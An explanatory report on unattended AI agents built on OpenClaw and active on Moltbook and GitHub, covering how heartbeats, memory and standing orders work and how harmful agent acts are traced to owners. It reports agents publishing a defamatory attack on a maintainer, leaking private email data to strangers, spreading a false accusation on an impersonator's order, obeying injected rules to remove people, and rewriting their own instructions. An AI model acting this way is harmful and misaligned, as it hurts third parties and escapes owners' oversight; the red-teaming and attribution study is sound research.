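# AI agents that run without human direction on open platforms: attribution, oversight and responsibility

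## What is an unattended AI agent, and in what senses does no human direct it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions as well as produce text. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after answering a message. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank New America, describes an agent as a system that plans a task, uses outside tools such as a calendar or a database, and works through the steps until it reaches a goal. The brief also warns that the term covers very different systems, from an email filter that drafts replies to software with broad permission to act across a person's accounts.

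An unattended AI agent acts for long periods without a human choosing or reviewing its individual acts. Many other agents work under supervision, as when a programmer asks for a change, watches the agent edit the files, and accepts or rejects the result. Since early 2026 many people have run unattended agents on their own computers or on rented servers, and have given them accounts on messaging services and social networks. When one of these agents insults a stranger, leaks a password or spends money, somebody has to work out whose agent it was, whether anyone chose the act, and who could have prevented it. The answers depend heavily on the sense in which no human was directing the agent.

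### How OpenClaw turns a model into an agent

Unattended agents reached a wide public through OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework (the program that supplies the loop, the tools and the records around a model). The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay and later renamed it Clawdbot. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained about its trademark, he changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw three days later. By then the project was two months old and had over 114,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). In February Steinberger announced he would join OpenAI and a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

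Other frameworks follow the same pattern. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) identifies three features they share: tools, a connection to messaging apps, and memory that persists between sessions.

OpenClaw's central part is a runtime called the gateway. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes it as a background process on the owner's machine or a rented server that receives messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services and passes them to a model. The model usually runs in its provider's data centre. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), the gateway can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others based on performance, cost or availability.

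Skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extend what the agent can do. Users share thousands of them on a public site. Willison warned that such scripts can steal cryptocurrency. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, reports that the lab's agents also install missing tools themselves.

The rest is mostly plain text. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the instruction files that an agent loads, among them AGENTS.md for operating rules, USER.md for facts about the owner, and SOUL.md for personality, including tone, opinions, humour and boundaries. OpenClaw advises owners to keep security policy out of SOUL.md. All these files become part of the text that the model receives, so they work only as far as the model follows them and do not change what the software permits.

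### One wake-up cycle

A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals, so it can act when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login. The gateway skips the cycle before calling the model if the time is outside any hours the owner has set for the agent, if the agent is already busy, if its checklist exists but is empty, or if the gateway can't find an address at which to reach the owner.

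The gateway then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. As OpenClaw's *Agent loop* explains, the system prompt combines OpenClaw's base instructions, the skills and the workspace files. By default, the context also includes the history of the main conversation. It ends with a fixed heartbeat message, with the agent's checklist attached, where the owner's message would normally go, so the model receives a user turn that no user typed. Hermes, another agent framework, works the same way, as Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* shows.

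Suppose the checklist contains one of OpenClaw's own sample lines, a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. The model returns a structured request to use the email tool. The gateway checks the request against the tool's specification, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another request. By default, a heartbeat turn may last up to ten minutes, but if the agent has started a long background command, the turn that picks up the result may last up to 48 hours.

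At the end, the model either returns a code word for silence or writes an alert. The gateway sends an alert to the owner as a direct message, but sends nothing if the model returns the code word. It saves the turn in a transcript in a local database and keeps an audit ledger of which tools ran and how each run ended, without the contents. The chat window hides heartbeat messages and bare acknowledgements, so an owner who scrolls back may see no trace of a quiet cycle, although the transcript can still contain it.

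OpenClaw's defaults have become somewhat more cautious. According to an earlier version of its documentation, OpenClaw by default did not send the result of a heartbeat to anyone, though the agent could still act through its tools. The newer default sends alerts to the owner and skips the scheduled cycle if it finds no address for the owner. But the alerts may still go unread, because the check only confirms that the settings contain an address.

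### What memory, a standing goal and a budget each add

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's continuity comes from records it writes and later reads back. The section on memory in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the default file of operating rules, begins "You wake up fresh each session." The agent keeps raw notes in a daily log and a shorter selection in a file called MEMORY.md. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of OpenClaw, also found a local database that stores fragments of text with numerical codes for their meaning, which lets the agent search old notes by topic.

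*ZoneClaw* (2026), a paper on attacks against such memory, puts the mechanism in one line:

C₀ = W ∥ u

Here C₀ is the context at the start of a session, W is the text of the memory files, u is the user's instruction, and the sign between them means that the software places W in front of u. On a scheduled heartbeat, u is the same message every time, so any difference between one heartbeat and the next must come from W, the saved conversation or tool results. The agent can write to W itself, so a single entry can govern what it does for weeks.

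It is less clear how much agents use this memory. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the agent social network Moltbook, describes the agents there as having no persistent memory across sessions. That is hard to reconcile with the platform's instructions, quoted in the paper, that each agent record the time of its last visit. Most likely, the framework offers a memory but many agents on the site make little use of it.

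A standing goal gives the agent work to do each time it wakes. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* recommends that owners write programs that give the agent "permanent operating authority", each with a scope, a trigger, a list of actions that need approval and a rule for when to stop and ask. In its sample program for social media, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval to publish without review. The sample also includes the rule "Never identify as AI in public-facing content".

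Such approval rules are sentences in a prompt, and a model can misread or ignore them. The rules can also conflict. Under the default AGENTS.md, the agent must ask before it sends emails, posts in public or does anything else that leaves the machine, yet it may "commit and push" its own changes without asking, and pushing normally copies files to another server. OpenClaw also has a firmer control, an approval manager that holds high-risk tool calls until a person authorises them. Whether a human directs a given act therefore depends partly on which kind of control the owner relied on.

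An agent's budget limits how long it can run unattended. Each heartbeat is a full run of the model, and providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens when it sends the full conversation history, and 2,000 to 5,000 when it starts in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens with the full history, or 96,000 to 240,000 with fresh sessions. The same credit therefore lasts 20 to 50 times as long with fresh sessions, and an agent that earned its own money might not need anyone to add credit.

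### Where the goal comes from

The owner is the obvious source of human direction. An owner who writes a standing order has chosen the agent's purpose, if not its individual acts, and the order remains as evidence of that choice.

A platform can also supply the goal. To join Moltbook, an owner sends the agent a link to a file of instructions. Willison found in January 2026 that these included adding a recurring task to the agent's own heartbeat checklist. Every four hours or more, the agent was to fetch another file from Moltbook's server and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote a version with an interval of 30 minutes. The owner agrees to join, but the platform operator writes the instructions the agent fetches and can change them at any time without asking the owner. Willison warned that the site's owner might turn malicious or that an intruder might take over the site.

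The third source is text that the agent wrote earlier. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains the sentence "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. The default AGENTS.md encourages the agent to revise its operating rules when it learns a lesson. In current versions, the agent can replace its whole heartbeat checklist during a heartbeat. The standard heartbeat message also directs it to a scheduling tool for recurring tasks, which it can use to schedule its own future runs. After some weeks of such changes, an owner may be unable to tell which sentence led to an action or whether a person wrote it.

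### The parties around an agent

An unattended agent still depends on other people's services. Six parties matter most.

| Party | What it supplies | With OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Accounts, keys, first funds and first instructions | The person or firm that installs it |
| Model provider | The model's output | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek, for example |
| Framework maintainer | The code and the default instruction files | The OpenClaw Foundation |
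| Platform operator | An account, a way to post, sometimes instructions | Moltbook or X |
| Cloud host | The machine on which the gateway runs | A company that rents out servers |
| Payment service | A means to hold and send money | A card issuer or a cryptocurrency wallet provider |

Not every agent involves all of these parties. An owner who runs a small model at home needs no model provider, and one who keeps the gateway on a spare computer needs no cloud host. The maintainer has published the code under a licence that lets anyone copy and alter it, so it has no practical way to recall copies. Authors of skills, who are often anonymous, are another party whose instructions the agent may follow. The parties also see different parts of the agent's activity. The model provider receives the text of each call, the platform operator sees the posts, and the host may see little more than how busy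 the server is.

### Four meanings of "no human directs it"

In the mildest case, the agent has an owner who could step in but is not watching. Jack Luo, a computer science student, said in February 2026 that he had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on a dating site, MoltMatch, and was screening possible partners. Luo had not asked for this, but anyone with a complaint could find him, and he could switch the agent off.

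The owner may instead be unknown. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that an agent registers on Moltbook with a single request that requires no login, after which a human confirms the account by email and a post on X. If the owner uses a throwaway mailbox and a new X account, a person the agent defames has only a nickname to cite in a complaint. The owner may still be watching every post, but outsiders cannot tell.

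An agent's owner can also be publicly known but unable to stop it. A company might start an agent inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that seals a running program off from the machine's owner, and let the program create keys that the company never sees. The company can still answer questions and perhaps pay damages, but it cannot alter the program or take back the money the agent holds. Someone else may still be able to stop the agent, such as the cloud host, which could shut the machine down.

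Finally, the owner may be gone. A sole trader might die, or a start-up might dissolve, after prepaying a year's server rent and a large balance of model credit. The owner's messaging address remains in the settings, so the heartbeat passes its check and the agent keeps sending alerts to a phone nobody answers. The agent stops when the credit runs out or someone else closes an account.

For governance purposes, an agent is ownerless in any of the last three situations, when its owner cannot be found, has lost control or no longer exists. Luo's agent was only unattended, so a duty on owners to check more often could have helped. Such a duty does not help when nobody can identify the owner, or when a company lacks the keys and control has to lie with a host or a platform. If the owner has died or been dissolved, there may be no one left to sue. One situation can also turn into another, as when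 an inattentive owner dies. A stranger who sees the agent's posts often cannot tell whether its owner is hiding or gone.

### Platforms that a company runs and networks that nobody runs

An open platform is a service or network that an agent can join with little or no approval. On Moltbook or X, a company controls the servers and can suspend an account, delete a post, give records to a court or change the rules. On Moltbook, the company can also change the agents' instructions.

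A public blockchain such as Ethereum has no counterpart to that company. Thousands of independent computers keep copies of a shared ledger and use a common procedure to agree on changes. A program opens an account by generating a secret key, and whoever holds the key can move the funds. Nobody checks the holder's name, and no administrator can close the account or reverse a payment. However, companies that provide services around the blockchain, such as exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, can refuse a customer.

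Agents already mix the two kinds of platform, at least in what they write. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses in Moltbook data and confirmed a transaction history for 3,529 of them. A conversation on a site with an operator can therefore easily point to an account that no operator can freeze. The count does not show how many agents hold money, because an address in a post may belong to the agent, its owner or a stranger.

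## How much of what agents do on open platforms happens without human direction?

Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where only agents may post and people may only read. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. He said he had directed an AI assistant to build it and had written none of the code himself. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of the site's first two weeks, reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents posted about whether they were conscious, announced a religion called Crustafarianism with crustacean symbols, and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Sceptics suspected that people had written the most striking posts or told agents to write them.

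### Agents and owners on Moltbook

At first nothing prevented one person from registering thousands of agents on Moltbook. On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook had left its database open, which let anyone take control of any agent. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found a key to the database in the code that Moltbook sent to visitors' browsers. The key gave access to 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. The records linked these agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Moltbook went offline, closed the gap and reset every agent's login token.

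Before the reset, a post under an agent's name could have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger. Even without the leaked keys, a person could post by copying the commands that agents use, as the Wired journalist Reece Rogers did. In February Moltbook added a maths puzzle in garbled text, which a language model can solve much faster than a person. But a person can have a model solve the puzzle and then post whatever they like, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model chose the post.

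The ratio of 88 to 1 probably overstates how many agents each owner was running. Li found 55,932 agents that had posted or commented by 10 February, fewer than 4% of the 1.5 million. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who followed the site until 9 March, found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, and only eight of those accounts had more than one agent. However, someone who opened a new X account for each agent would look like many separate owners. Some people may have done this, since about 71% of the accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and Li found large groups of agents with near-identical names, including 167 variants of "coalition_node".

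Zerhoudi and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked on 11 February, when 33,790 agents posted or commented. This contradicts Li's claim that month that the site had largely wound down by the 6th. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March, and it was still taking posts in late July. On 6 June the site claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which people had verified 206,839, or about 7%.

### What posting times can reveal

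Li tried to separate agents that act on their own from agents that people prompt. The method relies on the heartbeat: an agent that posts only when its timer fires should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who prompts an agent at odd moments will break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = σ / μ

Here μ is the average gap between an agent's posts, and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps, which measures how much they vary. An agent with gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours scores 0.09, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours scores about 1.35. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous, agents above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

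Only 9,838 agents had at least five posts, the minimum for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. Each group's share of posts may differ, because the typical autonomous agent posted 11.3 times a day and the typical human-influenced agent 5.0 times.

The autonomous share also changed sharply over time. It was 9.2% from 30 January to 2 February, rose to 47.9% from 3 to 6 February, just after the site came back online, and fell to 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. The figure for the whole fortnight is lower than those for the last two periods because an agent can keep an even rhythm for a few days and lose it later.

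Li used the key reset as a natural experiment to check the method. After the reset, an agent could not post until someone gave it a new key, so agents whose owners were actively prompting them should have come back first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li treats this as the main validation of the method.

The validation has serious problems. Li explains the jump to 47.9% by saying that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people returned. This contradicts both the account of the reset and the claim that human-influenced agents came back first. Irregular agents may have led for a few hours, with regular ones following over the next days, but Li's reason for the jump would still be wrong. The dates are also inconsistent. Li describes a 44-hour outage, but the start and end times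 in the methods section are almost 68 hours apart. Elsewhere Li dates the shutdown to 1 February, a day later, which would give 44 hours. If the later date is right, Li's comparisons of content before and after the outage omit a day of posts from one of the busiest periods.

The outage can also distort the scores. If an agent has twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 48 hours because the site was down, its CoV is about 1.5, and Li's rule would class it as human-influenced despite its otherwise perfectly regular posting. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but describes no correction for the outage. Agents that returned within six hours had probably posted before the shutdown, so their scores would be high whether or not a human was directing them. Newcomers had no such gap. The formula itself may therefore account for part of the 87.7%.

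Even without an outage, timing does not reliably show whether a person or an agent chose an act. An agent may wake every four hours but post only on some visits, so its posts are irregular even with no human involved. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's data, Moltbook changed its recommended interval from every few hours to 30 minutes, so an agent that followed both instructions would look less regular. Regular posts can also come from a person who schedules prompts at even intervals, as Li acknowledges.

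Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their data. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet their typical gaps between posts or comments were under four minutes. One produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, faster than any person can type. Li counted only posts, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments, so both results can be correct. But a program that works in bursts evidently looks irregular too.

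Li found no independent evidence to confirm that posting rhythm shows whether an agent acted without human direction. Timing had no significant association with promotional language, other marks of human involvement, or the characteristics of the owner's X account. Li had no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous against which to test the method, and 82% of agents posted too seldom to classify. Li also warns that the work took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. The 15.3% is best read as the share with a regular rhythm among agents that posted often enough to classify. The share that acted without human direction could be higher or lower.

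A person can also direct automated activity. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. These made up about 32% of the comments Li had collected in the early part of the study. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, but acknowledges as counterevidence that their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts. Whoever ran them could not have reviewed each comment, but the activity as a whole looks like a deliberate campaign.

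### Where six viral phenomena began

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each, Li used keywords to find the earliest matching post, classified its author's timing, and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage. A theme counted as probably human-seeded if its first author had irregular timing or its share of content fell by more than half after the outage. Li made an exception for phrases that Moltbook's own instructions had suggested.

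| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.22-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
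| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four of the themes' first authors could be classified. If 15.3% of agents were autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

The declines after the outage are also hard to interpret. All six themes fell, including "my human", whose decline Li attributes to a disruption to the platform's suggestions rather than a loss of human effort. The mix of content changed at the same time, with promotional posts rising from 20.1% to 28.0% and casual social posts falling by 59.8%. A theme might also fade because it is no longer new. The keywords were broad as well. "Existence" and "awareness" both counted as talk of consciousness, and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

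The evidence about some individual posts is firmer. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots and found that some led to human marketing accounts and others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. The viral posts are therefore poor evidence that agents developed these ideas alone, even though Li's method cannot establish that people wrote them.

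### How little the agents responded to one another

Even when no person prompted a post, other agents might have influenced it. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined this influence using 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. They counted a link whenever one agent responded to another, and found that only 3.3% of the 1.15 million links ran in both directions. Li found 1.09% in a smaller sample. For comparison, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30 to 60% for human online communities and 22% for Twitter, though the Twitter figure is based on follows rather than responses.

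In 91.4% of Moltbook threads with at least one comment, the author of the post never came back to comment. On Reddit, authors reportedly take part in 30 to 40% of their own threads. In 85.6% of the Moltbook threads, no comment received a reply. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. A program trained on human debates to recognise arguments found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the pairs of messages it compared, and disagreement in only 0.01%, but it may misclassify agents' messages because of that training.

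Lin and colleagues concluded that agents on Moltbook formed communities around shared themes without human intervention. A later study by Zerhoudi and colleagues found little focus within those communities. Of the 863 with enough posts to measure, 92.5% contained nearly every topic in similar proportions.

Some of these figures probably overstate how little agents converse. Moltbook's interface did not let the researchers page through long threads, and they fetched complete replies for only 7,243 of the busiest posts. Missing replies would make threads look flatter and authors seem less active in them. About two-fifths of all posts were automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens, which are not meant to start conversations. Until about 1 March, the recurring checklist that Moltbook gave agents had no step for checking replies to their own posts.

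Even so, agents that rarely answer each other can't have formed much of a society, and most of their posts must have had some other cause, though not necessarily a person at the keyboard. An agent on a timer can keep posting for weeks while its owner is asleep or gone, even if nobody reads the posts. Such posts are undirected in the ordinary sense, but they are little evidence of whether an agent can pursue a plan of its own.

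### Did these agents have memory or goals?

Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook's agents have neither persistent memory nor genuine goals. This challenges the common assumption in debates about unattended agents that they pursue a purpose over weeks and change with experience. If Moltbook's agents did neither, most of their behaviour would come from whoever wrote their instructions.

The claim is an assumption, not a result of the study. An agent's memory files are stored on its owner's machine, so public posts cannot show whether the files exist.

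The data do support the narrower claim that memory had little visible effect. Most agents were not active long enough for it to matter much. Among those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the study ended. Li likewise found that 474 of 629 early agents with regular timing did not post in the later part of the data.

It is also unclear what would count as a genuine goal. An agent that issues thousands of token-minting commands is working towards something, but its owner very likely set that purpose. Whether the owner did so matters more for responsibility than whether the agent has goals in some deeper sense. To find out who set the purpose, researchers would need the agent's instructions, its memory and a record of who wrote to it.

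### Agents with memory, email and system access

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had this kind of access. They ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock on isolated virtual machines rented from a cloud host. Four agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had memory files they could rewrite, email accounts, unrestricted use of their machines' command line, and access to a server on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail, which is known as red-teaming.

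The team reports eleven cases of failure and five attacks that did not work. It looked for single examples of what could go wrong, so its results do not show how often agents fail.

The agents had memory, timers and full control of a machine, but people still started most of their actions. The timers were unreliable and scheduled tasks often failed to run. A software upgrade on 10 February fixed only some of the faults. Even after the upgrade, the agents did not use their timers to work through a plan unless someone told them to. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and Ash, one of the Kimi agents, did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously.

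The researchers themselves sometimes misjudged who was in control. Once, two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going.

The team then tried to create a real loop. A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time. The agents continued for at least nine days, designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and used about 60,000 tokens. That is less than OpenClaw's estimate for one heartbeat with a full conversation history, so the cost was unlikely to stop them. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. A person gave the first instruction, but no person chose the messages that followed or asked for the protocol.

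Some unplanned behaviour was useful. A researcher asked Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, to move a file. Doug declined and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, which led both to post summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that the researcher's request looked like an attempt at manipulation, and the two settled on a stricter rule, though no one had asked them to make one.

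### Harm to people other than the owner

Several failures affected people who had no control over the agent. One researcher claimed to have an urgent problem and asked Ash, an agent he did not own, for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent, Jarvis, declined a direct request for a Social Security number that appeared in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis supplied it without redacting the number, bank details or medical information. The team had invented the identity for the test, but a real person's data would have leaked in the same way.

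In a test after the main two weeks, a researcher also got Ash to spread a false accusation against a fictional person. She changed her Discord display name to that of Ash's owner and gave the instruction in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of earlier suspicious requests. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several recipients wrote to ask about the message. Ash also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account was temporarily suspended.

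In another attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in Ash's memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. Ash followed them by trying to make other agents shut down and removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

The agents resisted some attacks. One refused more than fourteen variations of a request that used fake system commands and false claims of authority, and another refused to forge an email's sender. But the successful attacks exploit a weakness that better instructions alone may not remove. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's message and a document's contents as text in the same context, and it cannot reliably tell which of them has authority.

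In all of these harmful cases, the human directing the agent was a stranger, not the owner. An owner who doesn't supervise an agent therefore leaves it open to instructions from anyone who can send it a message. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the person who requested the data or whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards is responsible for such leaks, but they don't answer the question.

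The closest case to a harm that nobody ordered began when Ash published an account of its first week of work on Discord and Moltbook, naming six researchers without their consent. The team calls the post autonomous but refers back to an incident in which the owner had asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. If this was the same post, Ash added the names to a summary the owner had ordered.

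One of the six complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered. Ash removed the names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users. This went on for more than an hour, until the owner told Ash that the server belonged to Ash. Ash replied at once that it would stay.

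## How can an agent's act be traced to a person or company?

Shapira and colleagues always knew whose agent had misbehaved because they had set up all six themselves. Someone who meets an agent on an open platform may know only its nickname. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. About six days passed before anyone claimed the agent, and that person remained anonymous.

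### The MJ Rathbun case

MJ Rathbun worked through a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. On GitHub, outsiders propose changes to a project by opening a pull request, which the maintainers accept or close. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the account opened pull request 31132 in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue", proposing a change meant to give a minor gain in speed. Willison thought the change was clearly AI-generated, and the crustacean emoji on the account's profile pointed to OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the request because of a policy requiring human contribution, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*.

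The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog, dated 11 February, that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy and called him selfish. The post was about 1,100 words and, by Shambaugh's account, contained obvious factual errors of the kind language models make up. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

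In his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026, copy in the AI Incident Database), Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether Rathbun was theirs, and said the owner could reply anonymously. As proof, he asked the owner to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. Most impostors would have failed that test, but a stranger might have passed by persuading the agent to post the key, since some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested obeyed strangers.

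A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's history from GitHub's data. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept this up, so the record is good evidence that software was doing the work. It can't show whether the owner instructed the software during those hours. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but he thought the pattern reflected the habits of American GitHub users, because the agent had mostly been responding to other people.

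The agent did not help identify its owner. In one comment, it wrote that "MJ" had told it after the matplotlib incident to stop wasting tokens on arguments with maintainers. But it also gave "MJ" as the name of its own account, as if it had deployed itself. Shambaugh gave the comment little weight.

### What the anonymous owner said

The Decoder reports that the owner came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software by itself. Shambaugh's follow-up post, also copied in the AI Incident Database, quotes much of the owner's statement. The agent ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine and had its own accounts, which kept it away from the owner's personal data.

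Most of the agent's work ran on a schedule. The owner had told it to create timed reminders for almost everything and to manage them itself. When a reminder came due, it looked for mentions of its account, searched for projects to work on, changed code, opened pull requests or answered comments. It also had instructions to blog frequently about its work, so that the owner could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

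By this account, the agent sometimes consulted its owner. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me", and so gave up a chance to review what the agent said to strangers. After the agent reported the criticism of its post about Shambaugh, the owner wrote only "you should act more professional" and left it running.

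The owner also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. A provider that received the request to write the attack might have had no record of the earlier work, while another might have seen only routine programming.

The owner published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. It begins with "Your a scientific programming God!" and includes instructions to have strong opinions and champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down" is an instruction not to let humans or AI intimidate it. There are also rules against being "an asshole" and leaking private information. Shambaugh found the file remarkably ordinary because it contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

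The owner could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech were added to the file or changed. The agent could edit the file, as long as it told the owner. The owner said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up ideas. So either the owner wrote the lines and forgot, or the agent wrote them and the owner missed or never received a notice. A dated history of the file could show which happened, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the owner came forward.

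### How much rests on the owner's word

GitHub's records confirm what the account did and when. The owner published the statement on the agent's blog, which shows that the owner controlled the blog at that time. No public evidence confirms the setup, the use of several providers, the wording of the private messages, or the claim that the owner neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand.

The text of SOUL.md has only slightly better support. The agent published the same file, minus the last several lines, in a post about its configuration. But the owner could both write to the agent's blog and instruct the agent, so the two matching copies are not independent evidence. The owner's denial is also garbled at its key point. Shambaugh quotes the owner as writing "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, but an investigator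 would want to confirm this with the owner.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the owner's instruction or approval. He cited the speed of the research and writing, and the contrast between the agent's polished style and the owner's misspelt prose. The owner's text also had curly apostrophes, as a word processor makes them, while the agent's had straight ones. Shambaugh added that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behaviour for a troll.

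Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack. The owner was anonymous, offered only a half-hearted apology, and could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story spreading, which suggests a possible profit motive, though he thought opportunists were more likely to have created it.

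Shambaugh assigned the remaining 5% to the possibility that a human was pretending to be an agent. He cited an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. This appears to be Li's figure for irregular posting times, and irregular timing does not show that people were posing as agents. The evidence for this possibility is therefore weaker than he suggested.

Rathbun's transcripts would probably show what led to the post, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub. If the owner released the transcripts, an investigator would still need to check them against a model provider's records, because they would come from a machine the owner controlled.

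### From act to account, from account to agent, from agent to person

To attribute an agent's act, an investigator has to connect the act to an account, the account to a running agent, and the agent to a person or organisation. A different party holds the evidence for each link.

The platform operator usually holds the evidence that connects an act to an account. On GitHub, much of this evidence is public, so anyone could see that crabby-rathbun had opened the pull request and posted the link. The operator may also have private login records. But an account's registered user may not be responsible for the account's actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found 14 login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Users had accidentally left them exposed on the internet. An investigator who looked only at the account could have blamed one of those users. Moltbook's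 open database created the same problem.

To connect the account to a running agent, the investigator has to find out whether a program was using it and, if so, which one. Outsiders can examine posting times and writing style, with the weaknesses already described. The agent's transcripts on the owner's machine, the model provider's logs and any cloud host's records are better evidence. A model provider that kept the text of its calls could search for the attack on Shambaugh and find the customer account that requested it.

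Switching an agent between providers conceals its overall conduct better than it conceals the owner, because one provider with the relevant text and the customer's payment details might be enough to identify the owner. But the victim doesn't know which provider to ask, and a provider is unlikely to hand over a customer's data unless legally compelled to. If the owner runs a model at home, no provider has such a record.

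The most likely sources for linking an agent to a person are payment records at the model provider or cloud host and the email address or phone number behind the account. Registries of agents are meant to record this link before anything goes wrong. In the Rathbun case, no outsider has established it. The owner's statement gave Shambaugh someone to address, but no name to put in a legal complaint. He asked the owner to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive on GitHub. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record.

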